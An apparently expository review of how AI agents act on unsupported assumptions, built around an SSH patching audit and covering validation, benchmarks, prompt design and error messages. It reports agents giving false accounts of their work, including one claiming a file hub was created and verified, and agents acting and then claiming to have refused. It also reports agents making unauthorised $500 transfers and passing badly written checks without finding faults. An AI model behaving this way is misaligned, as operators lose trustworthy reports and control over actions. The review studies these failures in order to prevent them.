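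The success supports the assumption only to the extent that it was more likely if the assumption was true than if it was false. If the upgrade would speed up logins 80% of the time when the old version is the cause of the slowness, and 60% of the time when it isn't, a success raises the probability that the old version is the cause from 20% to 25%. To separate the two explanations, the agent could restart the service without upgrading it and check whether logins speed up.

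In a patching audit, an agent might upgrade SSH on a host, scan the host again, and find that the warning has disappeared. The fix may have worked, but the new version may instead have failed to start, or a firewall may now be blocking the scanner. A second query should therefore confirm that the service is running and that the host has the repaired package.

*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) deals with this problem in software that copies security fixes to older branches of a project. The software repairs files that list jobs for GitHub to run automatically. A permissions block in these files sets what a job may access. A scanner warns about excessive permissions, but any explicit permissions block clears the warning, so a patch could clear it and still give a job too much access.

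The software therefore accepts a patch only if it passes four checks:

- A new scan finds none of the targeted weaknesses in the edited parts, and no new ones.
- The file is still valid.
- Jobs that the fix did not concern have kept their permissions.
- Every change belongs to the repair of a targeted weakness.

The last check does not use the scanner, so its evidence does not depend on the scanner's definition of a fix. It also catches a patch that silences the scanner by undoing other changes on the branch.

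### Evidence that ordinary code can verify

An agent that runs commands can learn from the outcomes, but it can also misread them. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives an example from security testing. An agent seemed to have read a protected file on the system it was testing. The output was real and looked as expected, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, the agent had read the password file on its own machine.

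Dolan-Gavitt, who builds security-testing agents at XBOW, reports that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real produces very many false positives. He attributes this to vulnerabilities being rare. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, so only about 1% of the people who test positive have it. For the same reason, most of a judge model's flags are wrong when few steps contain a hallucinated assumption.

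If only 1 in 10,000 servers in the audit were outdated, a positive result from the stronger check would be correct less than 0.5% of the time, instead of 92%. For even half of the positive results to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. A long list of findings therefore doesn't prove that a scan was thorough, and Red Hat's *Tutorial on how to process vulnerability scans* warns against treating it as proof.

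XBOW's solution is *deterministic validation*. The agent must submit evidence of what it found, and ordinary code, with no language model, checks that evidence. This works best with a *canary*, a long random string that the testers plant where an outsider should not be able to read it. The string can't be guessed, so an agent that returns it must have gained access to it. For some kinds of fault, the code instead repeats the agent's demonstration and measures the effect itself. One of these checks first sends the same normal request ten times to measure how much the responses vary on their own.

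A check that requires stronger evidence lets fewer false findings through but rejects some real faults that the agent could not demonstrate in the required form. Dolan-Gavitt also describes three cases where an agent passed a badly written check without finding a real fault. A canary is harder to cheat because the agent would have to guess a random string.

The team applied the method to software from a large public collection and reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more findings waiting. These results show that validation works on a large scale, but the slides give no measured false-positive rate. The "zero" in the title is also too strong. Dolan-Gavitt concedes that an agent can retrieve a canary through a feature the developers intended, as when software for a home storage device deliberately lets its users read every file. Some faults, such as errors in a program's business rules,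 are hard to validate automatically.

A patching audit can use a simpler test. For each finding, the agent has to name the host, the package and the full version string. Ordinary code then queries the package manager on that host and compares the result with the distributor's list of repaired versions. The finding "The SSH server is outdated" would fail because the port scan gave the agent no version to submit. The agent would have to run the version query first, so it would have evidence for its claim before the code checked it.

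The operator can also test whether the agent looked at each host by placing a different random string in each host's inventory record and requiring the agent to quote the string. A correct quote shows that the agent opened the record, but not that it understood the contents.

### Comparing the environment before and after

An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions did. *Agent-Diff* checks this by comparing the state of the environment before and after each run. It has 224 tasks in copies of four business services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Each service stores its state in database tables, and the benchmark saves every table at the start and end of a run. If T₀ is a table at the start and T₁ the same table at the end, then

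Added = T₁ \ T₀

Deleted = T₀ \ T₁

where the backslash means "the records in the first set that are not in the second". A record that keeps its identifier but has different contents counts as modified.

Each task comes with a list of the changes it requires. Any change the list does not cover counts as a side effect and reduces the task's score to zero, except for changes to fields that the benchmark ignores, such as timestamps. An agent that files the right document but also deletes an unrelated one therefore scores zero.

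In one task, the agent had to create a "hub", a shared collection of files, and add eight result files to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation, tried to add the files to a different kind of collection that it had never created. The service returned no error, only a record with empty fields. The agent then looked up the existing collections and found only "Favorites". It still reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. The run scored 0 out of 8, while a run with the relevant documentation scored 8 out of 8.

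The agent should have recognized from the empty fields that its assumption about the collection was unfounded. The absence of an error is weak evidence of success, because many services return no error even when they have changed nothing.

For the audit, the operator could save a list of the installed packages on every host before and after the run. Comparing the lists would show which packages the agent upgraded, whether it changed a host it should have left alone, and whether a reported upgrade took place. The first list would also preserve the old version numbers, which the upgrade removes from the server.

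The comparison does not detect lucky guesses, because an agent that guesses an identifier correctly produces the same final state as one that looks it up. *Agent-Diff* therefore also used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to search the trajectories for 31 types of error. The search covered nine models, each with and without documentation for the service, and 3,955 runs had usable labels. The table shows the share of runs with each group of errors.

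| Error group | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning failures, including assumption errors | 53.6 |
| Parameter errors, including invented identifiers and values | 43.3 |
| Hallucination | 36.8 |
| Incomplete execution | 29.5 |
| Execution errors, such as faulty code | 19.6 |
| Wrong choice of service function | 10.3 |

The share of runs with a hallucination ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. None of these figures is the rate of hallucinated assumptions in the sense used for the audit. The judge labelled unchecked guesses separately from asserted inventions, but *Agent-Diff* reports assumption errors only in combination with 15 other reasoning errors. The hallucination figure leaves out some fabrications, because invented identifiers count as parameter errors, and it includes false claims of success, which are about the agent's work rather than its premises.

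The labels may also be unreliable because the judge saw the score of each run it labelled, as well as one of the best runs on the same task. It could therefore judge an assumption by the run's outcome, and may have overlooked unfounded guesses in successful runs. *Agent-Diff* does not report how well the labels agree with human labels.

When agents had the relevant documentation, hallucination fell by 21.2 percentage points and reasoning failures by 25.9, but the pass rate rose by only 7.0. Presumably, many of the runs that avoided one of these errors would have passed anyway or still failed for another reason. If so, counting only failed runs would have missed much of the improvement in the agents' reasoning.

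### When the observation is false

All these tests assume that the environment's responses are accurate, but administrators sometimes falsify them. *Reverse Fingerprinting* (2019) made a web server report PHP 7.1.1 as version 20.9.85, and a version scanner repeated the false number. This fake was easy to spot because PHP had only reached version 7. An agent would have no such clue if the server reported a plausible version.

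*Adding Salt to Pepper* (2018), a security assessment of the humanoid robot Pepper, describes a defensive tool called Portspoof that makes all 65,535 TCP ports on a host appear open and gives the unused ones false service banners. Port 22 on such a host accepts connections, but there may be no SSH server behind it, even if a version scan reports one. The number of open ports should arouse suspicion, but an agent that scans only port 22 will not notice it.

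A *honeypot* is an entire decoy system that defenders set up to attract and observe intruders. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built a test network of 8 decoys and 12 real machines. A method that used only the service banner identified 3 of the 8 decoys and misclassified one real machine as a decoy. Adding details such as the version and operating system did not improve the result. A closer analysis of how the services responded identified 4 of the 8 decoys.

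As with an altered version number, an agent that accurately reports a decoy's banner has made a supported but false claim, not a hallucinated assumption. Later outcomes may not correct the claim, because a decoy can also simulate the response to an action. Xie and colleagues therefore did not treat a connection or a banner as proof of success.

With only eight decoys, the share of them that a banner reveals could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Two fifths of the hosts in the test network were decoys, far more than in an ordinary company network, so the study shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

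The agent needs an independent source to check a banner, because a false banner reads the same every time. In an audit of the company's own network, the agent can log in to the host with the company's permission and query the package manager. The administrator can also give the agent a list of decoys at the start. Once that list is in the evidence pool, the claim that a decoy is a real server changes from supported to contradicted.

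## Why agents speculate, and how the prompt changes it

An agent with a list of decoys doesn't have to guess what is a decoy, but no operator can foresee every question the agent will face, so it helps to know why agents guess. A model may fill a gap with whatever is typical in its training data, it may have to answer when it has nothing to say, or the description of its environment may omit or obscure a fact it needs. The operator can work on all three causes through the *prompt*, the instructions and data that the model receives before it answers.

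### Gaps filled from training

Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately insecure Linux machine. The model proposed commands, and a script ran them and returned the output. After each command, the model had to name possible weaknesses. Because the script logged everything, Happe and Cito could ask whether a suggestion came from something the model had looked up or from preconceptions it had formed in training.

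Some of the model's suggestions were based on a file it had just read. Others named a well-known Linux flaw that it had not checked for on this machine. Happe and Cito consider these reasonable guesses about a Linux system, but nothing in the log supports them. Now and then the model suggested running a script it had no reason to think existed, probably because its training data included security write-ups with a script of that name. Happe and Cito compare the model to a colleague giving advice over the phone, who has preconceptions and a very limited view of the machine.

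They give no counts, and a log can show that a suggestion lacked support but not where it came from. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain the moves of other agents in a simulated rescue mission with 20 rooms. Some agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers selected moves that fitted both strategies.

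Without any record of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 named the right strategy for 70% of these moves when the agent was rescuing and for none when it was exploring. With samples of the agent's behaviour, the figures were 60% and zero. Each figure is based on 20 explanations. GPT-4 seems to have assumed that an agent on a rescue mission rescues people, so the 70% doesn't reflect any insight into the agent.

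### Required answers

An agent that must give a reason for every action will give one even when it has none. The evidence for this cause is less direct. In the root-cause experiments by Riddell and colleagues, the models had to propose three causes for each fault, and most of the models' records contained a claim with too little evidence. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents made up missing tool arguments instead of asking the user for them. Happe and Cito's prompt asked for weaknesses after every command, even if the output showed none. None of this isolates the effect of requiring a reason, which would take a comparison of the same agent with and without the requirement.

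Training can push in the same direction. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the usual training of search agents mainly rewards correct answers and has no reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "unknown" both earn 0. Guessing then pays whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)k on average, so it beats "unknown" only if

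p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains (k = 4), the agent should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. *I-CALM* (2026) puts this kind of scoring rule into the prompt for question answering, and an audit prompt could do the same for true and false findings. The rule helps only if the model can tell roughly how sure it is, and it may not deter an agent that is very sure of an assumption, such as that small companies have outdated servers.

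### Missing and unclear observations

Sometimes the agent receives the relevant fact in a form it misreads. In the CAGE 4 simulation, language models defended parts of a network and sent each other eight-bit messages. The first five bits show which agents' networks malicious activity came from, the next two give the level of compromise in the sender's network, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. With the agents numbered from 0, the message 00010100 means that malicious activity came from agent 3's network, an intruder has user-level access in the sender's network, and the sender is not busy.

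*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* reports that agents misread messages they received as bits, along with compromise levels and security events, even though the prompt described the rules of the simulation. A short program can decode such a message without error, so it seems better to give the agent the decoded sentence.

The same study found that an undefined term can have a similar effect. Until the researchers added a short definition of every action to the prompt, the model assumed that the "Remove" action disconnected a host from the network, when it actually deleted malicious processes. An auditing agent could make the same mistake with a tool called "update", which might install new packages or only refresh the list of available ones.

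Environments also omit information. *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukàš et al., 2023) describes NetSecGame, a simulated network in which an agent plays an intruder. Actions in the game can fail without notice, so the agent cannot distinguish a failed scan from one that found nothing. The researchers switched such failures off for their experiments. A description for an auditing agent should distinguish "scanned, nothing found", "scan failed" and "not scanned".

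In a second simulation, the agent sometimes found every computer except the last, declared that it had succeeded and refused to search further. Rigaki and colleagues solved this by telling the agent that the network had more than 20 computers, although it had only 11. The agent kept searching, but the prompt had put a false statement into its evidence pool, and any claim based on that statement would be supported by the evidence but false. For an audit, it would be safer for the prompt to state the real address range and require a result for every address in it.

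### A prompt for the audit

Each cause suggests a different change.

| Cause | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| The model fills a gap with what is typical | Separate fields for what the agent observed, what it inferred and what it does not know, with a quoted observation for every factual claim |
| The agent has to give an answer | "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and finding something out is an acceptable reason for an action |
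| The description omits or obscures facts | Definitions of all tools, decoded messages, and explicit entries for failed and missing checks |
| A wrong guess costs the agent nothing | A checking action before any action that depends on an unknown |

The instructions for the auditing agent might read as follows.

> Before each action, fill in these fields.
>
> Observed: facts from the task or tool output. For each one, give the step and quote the line.
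>
> Inferred: what follows from these facts, and the rule you used to infer it. Write "probably" if the rule has exceptions.
>
> Unknown: anything the next action depends on that no observation establishes. Write "none" if there is nothing.
>
> Action: if Unknown is not "none", choose an action that would settle it, or ask the administrator. State what you will do for each possible result.

The action comes last because a model writes its answer from beginning to end. If the action came first, the model would fill in the other fields after choosing what to do.

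Under the old prompt, the agent wrote: "Port 22 is open and SSH runs there. The server is outdated and has a known flaw, so I will schedule an upgrade." The table shows a rationale that follows the new instructions, and the one the agent might write two steps later.

| Field | After the port scan | After a package query and Ubuntu's July notice |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Port 22 accepts connections (step 2, "22/tcp open ssh") | The installed package is 8.9p1-3ubuntu0.16 (step 3), and the notice lists the same version as repaired (step 4) |
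| Inferred | An SSH server probably answers there, since SSH normally uses port 22 | The server has the July fixes, since the full version strings match |
| Unknown | The installed version, and whether it lacks security fixes | none |
| Action | Query the package manager. If the version is older than the repaired one, report it, and otherwise record the host as patched | Record the host as patched against the July notice |

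Unlike the old version, the new one has no unsupported claims. More importantly, the agent now queries the package manager instead of scheduling an upgrade the server does not need.

A program can look up each quoted line at the stated step, but reviewers should also check the Unknown field. An agent that still lists the version as unknown after step 3 has overlooked an observation, and one that writes "none" in that field after the port scan has hidden an assumption.

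Grid-Mind's directives partly overlap with the audit prompt, since they forbid the agent to state a value that no simulation produced. The main difference is that the audit prompt also tells the agent what to do when it lacks the value. Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination, but there are tests of similar prompts.

### Listing what is present

Rigaki and colleagues noticed that some models, especially GPT-3 and the open models they tried, proposed actions on things that the current state did not contain. A model would scan an address missing from the state, or try to copy data that did not exist. The published prompts already had rules against this, such as scanning only networks listed as known, so the weaker models probably needed more than a prohibition.

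One of their agents used two prompts in sequence. The first contained the rules, the current state and an instruction to "List the objects in the current status" and the actions possible with each. The second included the resulting list and an instruction to give the best action. The table compares this agent with two that used a single prompt. One of these also kept track of repeated actions and varied the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is. Each agent played 30 episodes of up to 60 steps in a small network with no defender.

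| Agent | GPT-3.5 win rate (%) | GPT-4 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0 | 100 |
| Single prompt, varying temperature | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| Two stages, objects first | 33.3 | 100 |

GPT-3.5 went from no wins to ten, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The study didn't count hallucinations, so it doesn't show whether listing the objects stopped the model from inventing them. According to Rigaki and colleagues, one of GPT-3.5's main problems was that it got stuck and repeated actions. Their agent with the varying temperature, designed to address this, won eight episodes without listing any objects. The two-stage agent may therefore have won mostly because it repeated itself less.

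With GPT-4, the single-prompt agent already had a measured win rate of 100%, though two of its runs stopped early because of a usage limit, so the true rate may be slightly lower. The two-stage agent needed fewer steps on average. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these results are mainly of historical interest, but the first-stage question is easy to add and its answer is easy to check against the state.

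### Giving the agent a rule

Adding data to the prompt does not necessarily reduce hallucinations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared three prompts for explaining an agent's move: one with no record of the agent's behaviour, one with sample situations and the agent's actions in them, and one with a *decision path*.

To obtain a decision path, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. For a given situation, they followed the tree from the first question to the action and put the questions and answers along that path into the prompt as text. If the questions on the path are only about unexplored rooms, and none are about rubble in plain view, the agent is probably exploring.

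When the prompt included the decision path, GPT-4 named the right strategy for 90% of the ambiguous moves, whether the agent was rescuing or exploring. It also hallucinated much less than with either of the other prompts. Giving it samples sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no record. The researchers inspected the explanations and found that GPT-4 tended to be cautious when it had no record, so its explanations contained fewer hallucinations but were also less accurate.

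These were explanations of another agent's moves, so they apply to an agent's own rationales only by analogy. For the audit, they suggest giving the agent a rule for interpreting its observations instead of just adding scan output, such as "a server lacks a fix if its full package version is lower than the repaired version in the distributor's notice". With this rule, the agent can also see that it needs both versions, neither of which it has after a port scan.

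However, a rule alone can leave out too much. When a rescuing agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 predicted its next move correctly in 40% of cases when given the decision path, 75% when given the samples, and 65% when given no record. The path covered only the current decision, and the next move depended on other facts. Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the path. The audit prompt should likewise keep the relevant scan output next to the rule.

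The amount of hallucination in an explanation did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 predicted the agent's next move. An operator who sees an agent complete more tasks under a new prompt therefore can't conclude that it hallucinates less, and would need to measure hallucination separately.

The operator should not count on readers to notice inventions either. In the same study, 29 people marked statements in the explanations that they thought were false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relation to the actual hallucinations, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The data is too weak to support that conclusion. The estimated odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained a hallucination, but the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 10, so readers could be bad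 at spotting hallucinations or quite good at it.

In the interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the correct one, because it could have been true of a different agent. An administrator might likewise accept "the server is outdated" because it is true of many servers. A quoted line next to each claim makes it harder to accept one just because it is plausible.

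### Permission to abstain

The most direct test of whether a prompt can discourage guessing comes from robotics. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph and an instruction and asked them to plan a robot's actions. None of the 6,069 instructions could sensibly be carried out as given. One called for a rubber duck that was not in the picture, and another called for "my favorite drink" when the robot had no information about the user's taste. The right response was to ask for clarification or decline.

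With an ordinary prompt, even the best model abstained only 39.0% of the time. When GPT-5.4 did not abstain, it most often picked one of several possible objects (964 cases) or treated an uncertain object as clearly seen (702). In 430 cases it invented an object, and in 134 it assumed something's state without verifying it. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes the same pattern, in which agents act as if a missing thing were there.

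Yeke and colleagues then changed the prompt for two models and tested them on 1,000 of the instructions. One change was a policy stating that abstaining is a valid response, and the other was worked examples.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, abstained (%) | GPT-5.4 Mini, abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| With a policy on abstaining | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| With examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
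| With both | 93.6 | 88.6 |

The models must already have been able to recognise most of these problems, since changing the instructions was enough to make them respond differently. This is encouraging for the audit, where permission to write "unknown" is very easy to add.

These rates probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work. The examples included one for each of the eight kinds of problem in the test, but a real agent will meet problems its prompt does not anticipate. More seriously, every instruction called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

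If agents rarely have reason to abstain, even a little needless refusal can cancel out the policy's benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 instructions are impossible, and refusing a good instruction is as bad as attempting an impossible one. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the policy would prevent about 73 errors on the impossible instructions. If it also made the model refuse just over 8% of the 900 good ones, it would cause as many errors as it prevented.

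In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention, so asking an agent to think harder does not seem to be a substitute for giving it permission to abstain. Yeke and colleagues suspect that further deliberation helps a model construct a plausible workaround.

Some of the failures would be close to good behaviour in an audit. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for a missing object and then assumed it would find the object. With a single photograph there is nowhere to search, but an auditing agent can and should look for what it is missing. Its mistake would be to plan only for the result it expects, so the audit prompt requires a plan for each possible result.

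### What caution costs

A version query takes seconds, but an agent that checks everything may never finish. Let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong, L the loss from acting on it in that case, and c the cost of a check that would settle it. The check is worthwhile if

c < pL

If a query takes 5 seconds and a needless upgrade interrupts the service for 10 minutes, the query is worthwhile whenever the assumption has more than about a 0.8% chance of being wrong. If an unknown would not change the action, a query is not worthwhile, because a wrong assumption about it does no harm. The prompt should therefore ask only for unknowns that the next action depends on. Otherwise the agent may look up a host's operating system before recording that one of its ports is open.

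A cautious prompt can also suppress good ideas. Happe and Cito's model suggested plausible flaws that it had not checked for, which a human tester might have found useful. A prompt that allows only claims with a quoted source would remove these suggestions. A better prompt lets the agent list a suspicion under Unknown with its reason, such as "whether the server lacks fixes (suspected because the host next to it does)". The suspicion then leads to a check and cannot be mistaken for a finding.

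The last drawback is needless hedging, which makes a report useless even when every sentence in it is defensible. *AgentAbstain* measures both this and the opposite error, acting when the agent should refuse or ask. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random gets at most 25%.

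Among 17 models, scores ranged from 33.0% to 59.5%. The top two reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but abstained correctly in only 65.4% of the others. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus 4.7 would have scored far higher than Gemini on a test of abstention alone, and lower on one that counted only completed tasks.

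An operator can build pairs like this from old audit logs. One version of the log includes the package query, and the other omits it. A good prompt makes the agent report the finding in the first case and run the query in the second. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, similarly concludes that faithfulness to a source, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered need to be measured separately.

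The test of a prompt has to use the model that will do the audit. In the CAGE 4 study, replacing plain instructions with a prompt that included a role ("cybersecurity expert") and examples raised o1-mini's average score from −3,890.5 to −3,022 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from −2,888 to −3,810. Much of this may be noise because each experiment had only two episodes, which is another reason to test a prompt on more than a few runs.

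### Hedged wording and unchanged actions

A prompt that asks for caution may change what the agent writes without changing what it does. In *AgentAbstain*, agents often pointed out a problem and carried on regardless. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

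In the worst cases, an agent acts and then claims to have refused. These cases made up 2.6% of all runs that called for abstention, but about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something. A reviewer who read only the agent's final message would count them as successes, so Liu and colleagues check the log for the forbidden action as well as the wording of the reply.

Some of the problems appeared only during the run, in a tool result. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem and went ahead anyway. An Observed field would at least make the agent write the result down, but writing it down may not change what the agent does. For example, an auditing agent could correctly enter "installed version" under Unknown and still schedule the upgrade.

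A program can prevent this failure. The upgrade tool could require the host, the installed version and the step at which the agent observed that version, and reject the call if that step doesn't contain it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a comparison of four conditions for question answering: an instruction to abstain, a gate outside the model that blocks unsupported answers, both together, and neither. Running the audit agent under the same four conditions would show whether the prompt changes its actions or only its wording, and how much of any improvement comes from the gate.

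## Feeding environment results back to correct the agent

A gate can block an upgrade based on a guess, but the agent still has to replace the guess with what it learns. A version query does little good if the agent reads the result but keeps its old assumption, as some of the root-cause agents studied by Riddell and colleagues did. The operator can make this less likely by having the agent write down what it expects, comparing the result with that expectation, and including the outcome of the comparison in the next prompt.

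### The correction loop

1. The agent states an assumption and what it expects to see if the assumption is true and if it is false.
2. It carries out the action.
3. A program, or the agent if the comparison is too complex for a program, compares the result with the two expectations.
4. The assumption gets one of three marks: confirmed, refuted or open.
5. The next prompt includes the assumption, its mark and the observation behind it.

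The agent has to write the expectations before it acts. Otherwise it can interpret almost any result as fitting its assumption. The two expectations also have to differ, or the result will not test the assumption.

Suppose the agent suspects that the SSH server on host 12 lacks Ubuntu's July fixes. Ubuntu's notice about them is already in the agent's evidence pool, and according to the task text, the host runs the Ubuntu release for which 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4 is the fixed package. The agent queries the package manager.

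| Result of the query | Mark | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A version below 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4 | confirmed | Report the missing fixes |
| 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4 or a later version | refuted | Record the host as patched |
| A timeout, or a reply without a version | open | Query again or ask the administrator |

The query returns 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4, so the next prompt contains this line:

> Host 12 lacks the July fixes: REFUTED at step 5. Installed version 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4, repaired version 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4.

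The mark belongs to the exact claim. "The server is outdated" could still be true in the sense that newer versions exist.

Refuting a claim also reopens any claim that depended on it, such as one about host 13. Marks can expire too, as when Ubuntu publishes another notice and "patched" has to be checked again.

### What the environment's messages should say

The loop depends on the messages the environment returns. An operator who writes the agent's tools can change these messages, which may be easier than changing the agent.

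| Situation | Unhelpful message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| A scan finds no version | An empty field | "Version not determined. Port 22 accepted the connection but sent no banner." |
| The agent may not install packages | "Operation failed." | "Action failed: this account may not install packages. Nothing was changed." |
| The host has no SSH package to upgrade | "Operation failed." | "Precondition false: openssh-server is not installed on host 12." |
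| The agent invents a host name | "Not found." | "The inventory has no host named db-2." |

The second and third situations need different messages because they lead to different marks. A missing permission gives no evidence about the server, so the agent's assumption stays open, whereas a missing package refutes the assumption that the host has one to upgrade. An agent that reads "Operation failed" in both cases has to guess the reason. It might write "a firewall is blocking the package server" and start changing firewall rules, adding a second invented cause to the first.

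Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how the wording of error messages affects whether agents recover. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.) They replayed tasks up to a tool call, made the call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same state with different error texts. They tested seven failure types, with 24 scenarios each. The table shows the average share of runs that recovered for four of these types.

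| Failure | "Operation failed." (%) | Cause stated (%) | Cause and a suitable tool call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

Stating the cause helped when a login had expired, which the agent could not see from its own call. When a resource was missing, the wording made no difference, because the agent could see the invalid identifier in its call. Naming the missing object therefore probably matters most when the agent has not already named it.

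The rate-limit case shows why error messages should not be judged by recovery alone. With the vague message, more than half of the runs recovered, presumably because the agents tried again and the test environment accepted the second call at once. When the message stated the real cause, most agents stopped, and fewer runs recovered. Xu and Wu did not label the agents' rationales, so their results don't show how often a vague error led agents to invent a cause.

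An error message can also suggest a step that the agent cannot take. When Xu and Wu added a terminal command to a message that gave an expired login as the cause, recovery fell from 82% to 45%, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. In their survey of 150 widely used MCP servers, 949 of 3,001 error messages suggested a next step, and about half of these steps depended on information about the caller that the server could not have. An operator who can't rewrite such messages can filter them. Recovery returned to 82% when a small model, given a short prompt, deleted the suggested step and kept the cause.

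Where the message appears in the conversation also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, even though retrying was the right response. The researchers then had the software that runs the model add a note with the failed call, its error and one sentence of guidance, such as "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments."

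Putting the note in a new user message and keeping the failed call in the record worked well overall, though it was not the best choice for every model. When the software deleted the failed call instead, Llama models often did not stop when they should have. On one benchmark, the note raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones.

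The note brought no measurable gain on a second benchmark of 24 tasks, which mixed visible failures with silent data corruption. Software can only annotate failures it detects, which is another reason for tools to report "version not determined" instead of returning an empty field.

The software guesses the kind of error from flags and wording, so its guidance can be wrong. If it calls a permanent failure temporary, an agent that believes it will make a supported but false claim. For this reason, Woo and colleagues give no guidance on ambiguous errors. Their note also disappears after one step, whereas the marks in the correction loop must stay in the prompt as long as the agent may need them.

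### Testing actions for consistency before carrying them out

Sometimes relying on a guess is too risky, so the operator wants feedback before the agent acts on the real system. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu describe a planner for this purpose and test it on incident response, the work of restoring a network after an attack.

The planner is designed to avoid hallucinated actions, meaning those that bring the task no closer to completion. If Tₜ is the time remaining at stage t and the planner chooses well from then on, action aₜ is hallucinated when

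E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

A reviewer can find an unsupported claim by reading the record, whereas a hallucinated action depends on effects that nobody may know yet.

Since the true times are unknown, the planner estimates them. At each stage, a language model proposes N candidate actions and predicts the time Tⁱ that would remain after each one. The planner then calculates how closely the predictions agree:

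λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (Tⁱ − T̄)²)

Here T̄ is the average prediction and β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. The score λ is 1 if all predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. If λ is above a threshold γ, the planner chooses the action with the shortest predicted time; otherwise it abstains.

The paper's examples use three actions and β = 0.9. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 steps give λ = 0.55, and predictions of 5, 60 and 120 give a λ of almost zero. The first set is meant to illustrate agreement, but the experiments used a threshold of 0.9, so the planner would have abstained in both cases. Even 10, 10 and 11 would give only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three must be identical to reach the threshold.

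When the planner abstains, it collects feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from a database, a security expert or a *digital twin* (a virtual copy of the network where the planner can safely try the action). The model receives this feedback in its prompt and proposes new candidate actions, and the cycle repeats until a set of candidates passes. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was effective or ineffective.

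The check can miss a hallucination because it compares the model's predictions with each other and not with the network. Suppose all three candidates are ways of upgrading the SSH server, and the model wrongly believes that the server is outdated. The predicted times will agree, and the upgrade will pass. The check can also reject a good action when the other two candidates are poor, because the predictions will then disagree.

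#### What the guarantee covers

The planner comes with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers collected 100 sets of candidates for which the action the planner would choose was hallucinated, and calculated λ for each. To let through at most a share κ of such cases, the threshold is set to the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉ when the n scores are in ascending order. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, this is the 96th score. For a new set of the same kind,

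P(the planner acts) ≤ κ

The proof assumes that the calibration sets and the new set are independent draws from the same distribution. A new type of attack, or a network unlike those in the calibration data, breaks this assumption.

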